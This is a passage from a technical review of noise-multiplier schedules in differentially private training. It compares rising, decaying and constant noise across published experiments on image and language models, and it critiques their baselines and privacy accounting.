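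They plot the schedules for two runs in this task. Both spend more privacy budget early, so the noise multiplier rises over most of the run. These runs may not be typical, because they are the ones, one per budget, in which the computed schedule had its largest advantage over a schedule based on a linear approximation. They still show that a standard decaying schedule can move the budget in the wrong direction. One possible reason is that disturbances to a randomly initialised network can grow for a while, as they do near a saddle point, before later steps shrink them.

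One of these runs also shows a limit of the square-root law, which is exact only when training responds linearly to noise. For this run, the linear formula predicted that the computed schedule would leave 43.5% more error than the linear schedule, which is derived from that formula. But in a simulation of the full noisy training on the same public data, the computed schedule left 31.65% less error. Over all ten seeds, the computed schedule's average advantage over the linear one was 5.1% at ρ = 0.5 and 2.8% at ρ = 0.25, and neither was statistically significant after correction.

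Biccari and Song conclude that any predictive advantage over the strongest simple rules remains an open question. Their experiments do not include secret random batches, a baseline with a tuned learning rate, or a network with more than 6,634 trained parameters.

### Evidence for rising noise

The rule that worked in the restart task uses privacy budget at each step in proportion to the learning rate, so σ_t² is proportional to 1/η_t. Wu and colleagues derived this rule, which raises the noise as the learning rate falls. In their experiments, it brought no clear gain over well-tuned constant noise.

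The more recent *Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD* (Huang and Xie, 2025) also raises the multiplier, despite its name. It divides training into three stages and sets the multiplier in each stage to 0.8 times that of the next, so the multiplier rises by 25% per stage and ends about 56% higher than it began. Only the clipping threshold decays, but the noise added to the gradient sum, σ_tC_t, can still fall if the threshold shrinks fast enough.

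They started with low noise because they think early training matters most when some classes are rare. They trained on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven classes, one of which dominates. Accuracy on the rare classes rose steeply at the start of an ordinary DP-SGD run and then levelled off, so they wanted the early gradients to be more accurate. With their preferred settings, the first 30% of the steps use about 45% of the privacy budget, if each step uses budget in proportion to 1/σ².

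The table compares Huang and Xie's method with constant noise and with the step-decay version of Chilukoti and colleagues' Auto DP-SGD, which reduces the noise during training. Huang and Xie used Rényi accounting for all three, which avoids the error in the original Auto DP-SGD accounting.

| ε | Constant noise | Falling noise (Auto DP-SGD, step decay) | Rising noise, falling threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
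| 3 | 78.53% | 79.68% | 80.68% |
| 8 | 79.63% | 80.33% | 81.03% |
| 16 | 80.53% | 81.18% | 81.98% |

Falling noise beat constant noise by 0.65 to 1.15 points, and rising noise beat it by 1.40 to 2.15 points. Both methods also changed the clipping, which may explain much of their gains. The 2.15 points is the advantage over ordinary DP-SGD, though the rising-noise paper's abstract gives it as the advantage over Auto DP-SGD. The advantage over Auto DP-SGD is 1.00 point at ε = 3.

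The experiment is too small to settle whether rising or falling noise is better. Huang and Xie report no repeated runs, and they chose the number of stages and the rates of change on the same dataset. Using four stages instead of three lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, more than the difference between rising and falling noise. They also set δ = 10⁻³, although the usual rule requires δ below 10⁻⁴ for a dataset of this size.

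### What the strongest private runs do

Practitioners usually fix ε and δ, then use an accountant to find the smallest noise multiplier that meets them, as *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (2026) describes. This gives one multiplier for the whole run. Most of the progress in accuracy has come from other choices.

In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8 from 71.7% to 81.4%, using constant noise and no extra data. They used large batches, averaged each image's gradient over several altered copies before clipping, averaged the model's parameters over recent steps, and tuned the learning rate and run length carefully. They found that each batch size has a best number of steps. This 9.7-point gain is several times larger than any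 gain from noise decay in an equal-length test, although it comes from many changes combined. They did not count the privacy loss from tuning.

The same applies to ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy there at ε = 8, training from scratch. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, raised this to 39.2% with constant noise (σ = 2.5), a constant learning rate and no momentum. About three points of the gain came from changing the run length at a fixed privacy budget. Accuracy was 36.1% with 72,000 steps and batches of 16,384, and 39.2% with 18,000 steps and batches of 32,768. In small-scale simulations, 9,000 steps and 288,000 steps both did worse than 18,000. A constant-noise baseline of the wrong length can therefore lose more accuracy than decay has gained in any equal-length test.

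*Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026) still uses a constant noise multiplier, and lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve. Its method changes only the step after noise is added, replacing each noisy gradient matrix with the nearest matrix whose singular values all equal one. This keeps the matrix's main directions and discards their sizes. It helps only when the batch is large enough for the true gradient's directions to survive the noise.

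Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, study a similar method on CIFAR-10 and on a 30-million-parameter language model, with one noise level per run. They tuned the batch size, learning rate and momentum for each optimiser, and found that the best batch size is 10 to 100 times larger with privacy than without it. The ranking of the optimisers on the language model also changed with batch size, so comparing noise schedules at a single batch size could be misleading too.

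A new method can improve greatly on the baseline in its own experiment and still be much less accurate than a well-tuned constant-noise run. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the best accuracy that Shanmugam and colleagues report is 50.3%, while De and colleagues had reached 73.5% four years earlier.

### When only the total noise matters

Sander and colleagues also found a simple rule for the privacy cost of large-batch training. If σ is above about 2, the cost of T steps at sampling rate q is close to

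ρ = q²T/(2σ²),

and the usual zCDP conversion then gives the approximate ε. For their best ImageNet run, q ≈ 0.0256, T = 18,000 and σ = 2.5, so ρ ≈ 0.94. At δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷ the formula gives ε ≈ 8.2, and their accountant gives 8.00.

The rule is stated for a constant σ, but it extends to schedules because Rényi privacy losses add across steps. If every σ_t is above 2, the total is about (q²/2)·Σ 1/σ_t², so the best schedule is the same as for known batches. In this range, a comparison of equal-length runs would also depend very little on the choice of accountant.

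Privacy loss rises quickly as σ falls below 2, which Sander and colleagues call a privacy wall. Their ImageNet run starts close to it. If the first 9,000 steps used σ = 3.5, the rule would allow σ ≈ 2.05 for the remaining 9,000, which is at the edge of the range where the rule holds. A steeper decay would reach the wall. A trainer could avoid this by doubling both the batch size and σ, which leaves the noise on the average gradient and the privacy loss almost unchanged but doubles the computation.

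### Why a large language model leaves little room for decay

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely under differential privacy. Training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The noise multiplier stayed at 0.614, far below the range where the total-noise rule holds. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

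The team tuned other settings. It predicted the final loss from the model size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size, building on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). For each combination of model size and noise ratio, it trained with seven learning rates and estimated the best one. The method cannot compare noise schedules because it uses a single noise ratio for the whole run.

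A rough calculation from the published settings suggests that decay would have gained very little. The training data contain roughly ten billion sequences, so each has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of entering a given batch. The central-limit formula gives an ε of about 0.3 for this run, but the true ε is 2 because δ is so small that the guarantee has to cover extremely rare events. The most important of these is a single step in which the batch contains the sequence and the noise falls more than six standard deviations in the direction that reveals the sequence's presence.

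The probability of such an event rises steeply as the noise falls. Near σ = 0.61, lowering the multiplier by 10% makes the event more than 100 times as likely. If the first half of the run had so much noise that it added nothing to δ, the second half could contribute twice as much to δ as before, but its multiplier could fall by only about 1.3%, from 0.614 to 0.606.

The best schedule is therefore almost flat, even if late steps matter much more than early ones. If one step has 100 times the influence of another, the square-root law for known batches would make its noise multiplier 68% lower. Near σ = 0.61, where privacy loss rises steeply as noise falls, the best reduction is about 8%. Larger batches would allow a higher multiplier and more room for decay, but the batches in this run already occupied 2,048 processors.

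### The missing test at scale

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published equal-length comparison of decaying and constant noise on ImageNet or on a large language model. The closest work is *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, in which Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) tested a method called RLDP on four language models with up to about seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on text they generated from hospital records, training only small added matrices called adapters.

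In RLDP, a second neural network adjusts the noise multiplier and the clipping thresholds during training. The network learned to raise the multiplier by up to 0.3 during roughly the first 15% of the steps and to lower it by 8% to 12% over the rest. Across models and privacy levels, RLDP reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text, by 5.4% on average compared with the best of seven constant-noise baselines at the same stated ε.

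RLDP's gain isn't good evidence for decay because the method also changes the clipping thresholds, which rise by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 in the early phase. Its second network also receives the loss and gradient norms of the private batches without added noise, and the privacy accounting doesn't include this leak.

The published equations also seem to understate the privacy loss. RLDP clips the gradient of each pair of adapter matrices separately and adds noise in proportion to that pair's threshold. One record can affect all the pairs, so with n pairs the effective noise multiplier is σ/√n, but the accountant uses σ. Mistral-7B, the largest of the four models, has 32 layers with two pairs each, so its effective multiplier is σ/8.

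At ImageNet scale, even the claim that gradients shrink during training is doubtful. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (2024) repeated the ImageNet set-up of Sander and colleagues with constant noise but without clipping. The noise had a larger norm than the gradient throughout, yet the norm of the average gradient grew during training. The signal-to-noise argument gives no reason to reduce the noise late in such a run. The contraction argument might, but nobody appears to have measured how quickly the effect of early noise fades on ImageNet.

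In the best ImageNet run, Sander and colleagues evaluate an exponential moving average of the model's parameters. This smooths out noise from the last steps, as averaging did in the quadratic example, so it already provides part of the benefit of decaying the noise. A fair test on ImageNet would therefore have to apply the same averaging to both the constant-noise and decaying-noise runs.

Such a test need not take much compute. Sander and colleagues found that the accuracy of a large-batch run can be predicted from a small-batch run with the same number of steps and the same ratio of σ to batch size. On CIFAR-10 accuracy hardly depended on the batch size, and on ImageNet it fell steadily as the batch size grew. They could therefore replace batches of 16,384 at σ = 2.5 with batches of 128 at σ ≈ 0.02, which cut a trial from four days on 32 GPUs to less than a day on one. The small runs have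 no useful privacy guarantee, but that doesn't matter for research on a public dataset. If the small-batch prediction also holds when the noise changes during training, an experimenter could scale down a decaying schedule in the same way, tune both methods equally, and then run each once at full size.
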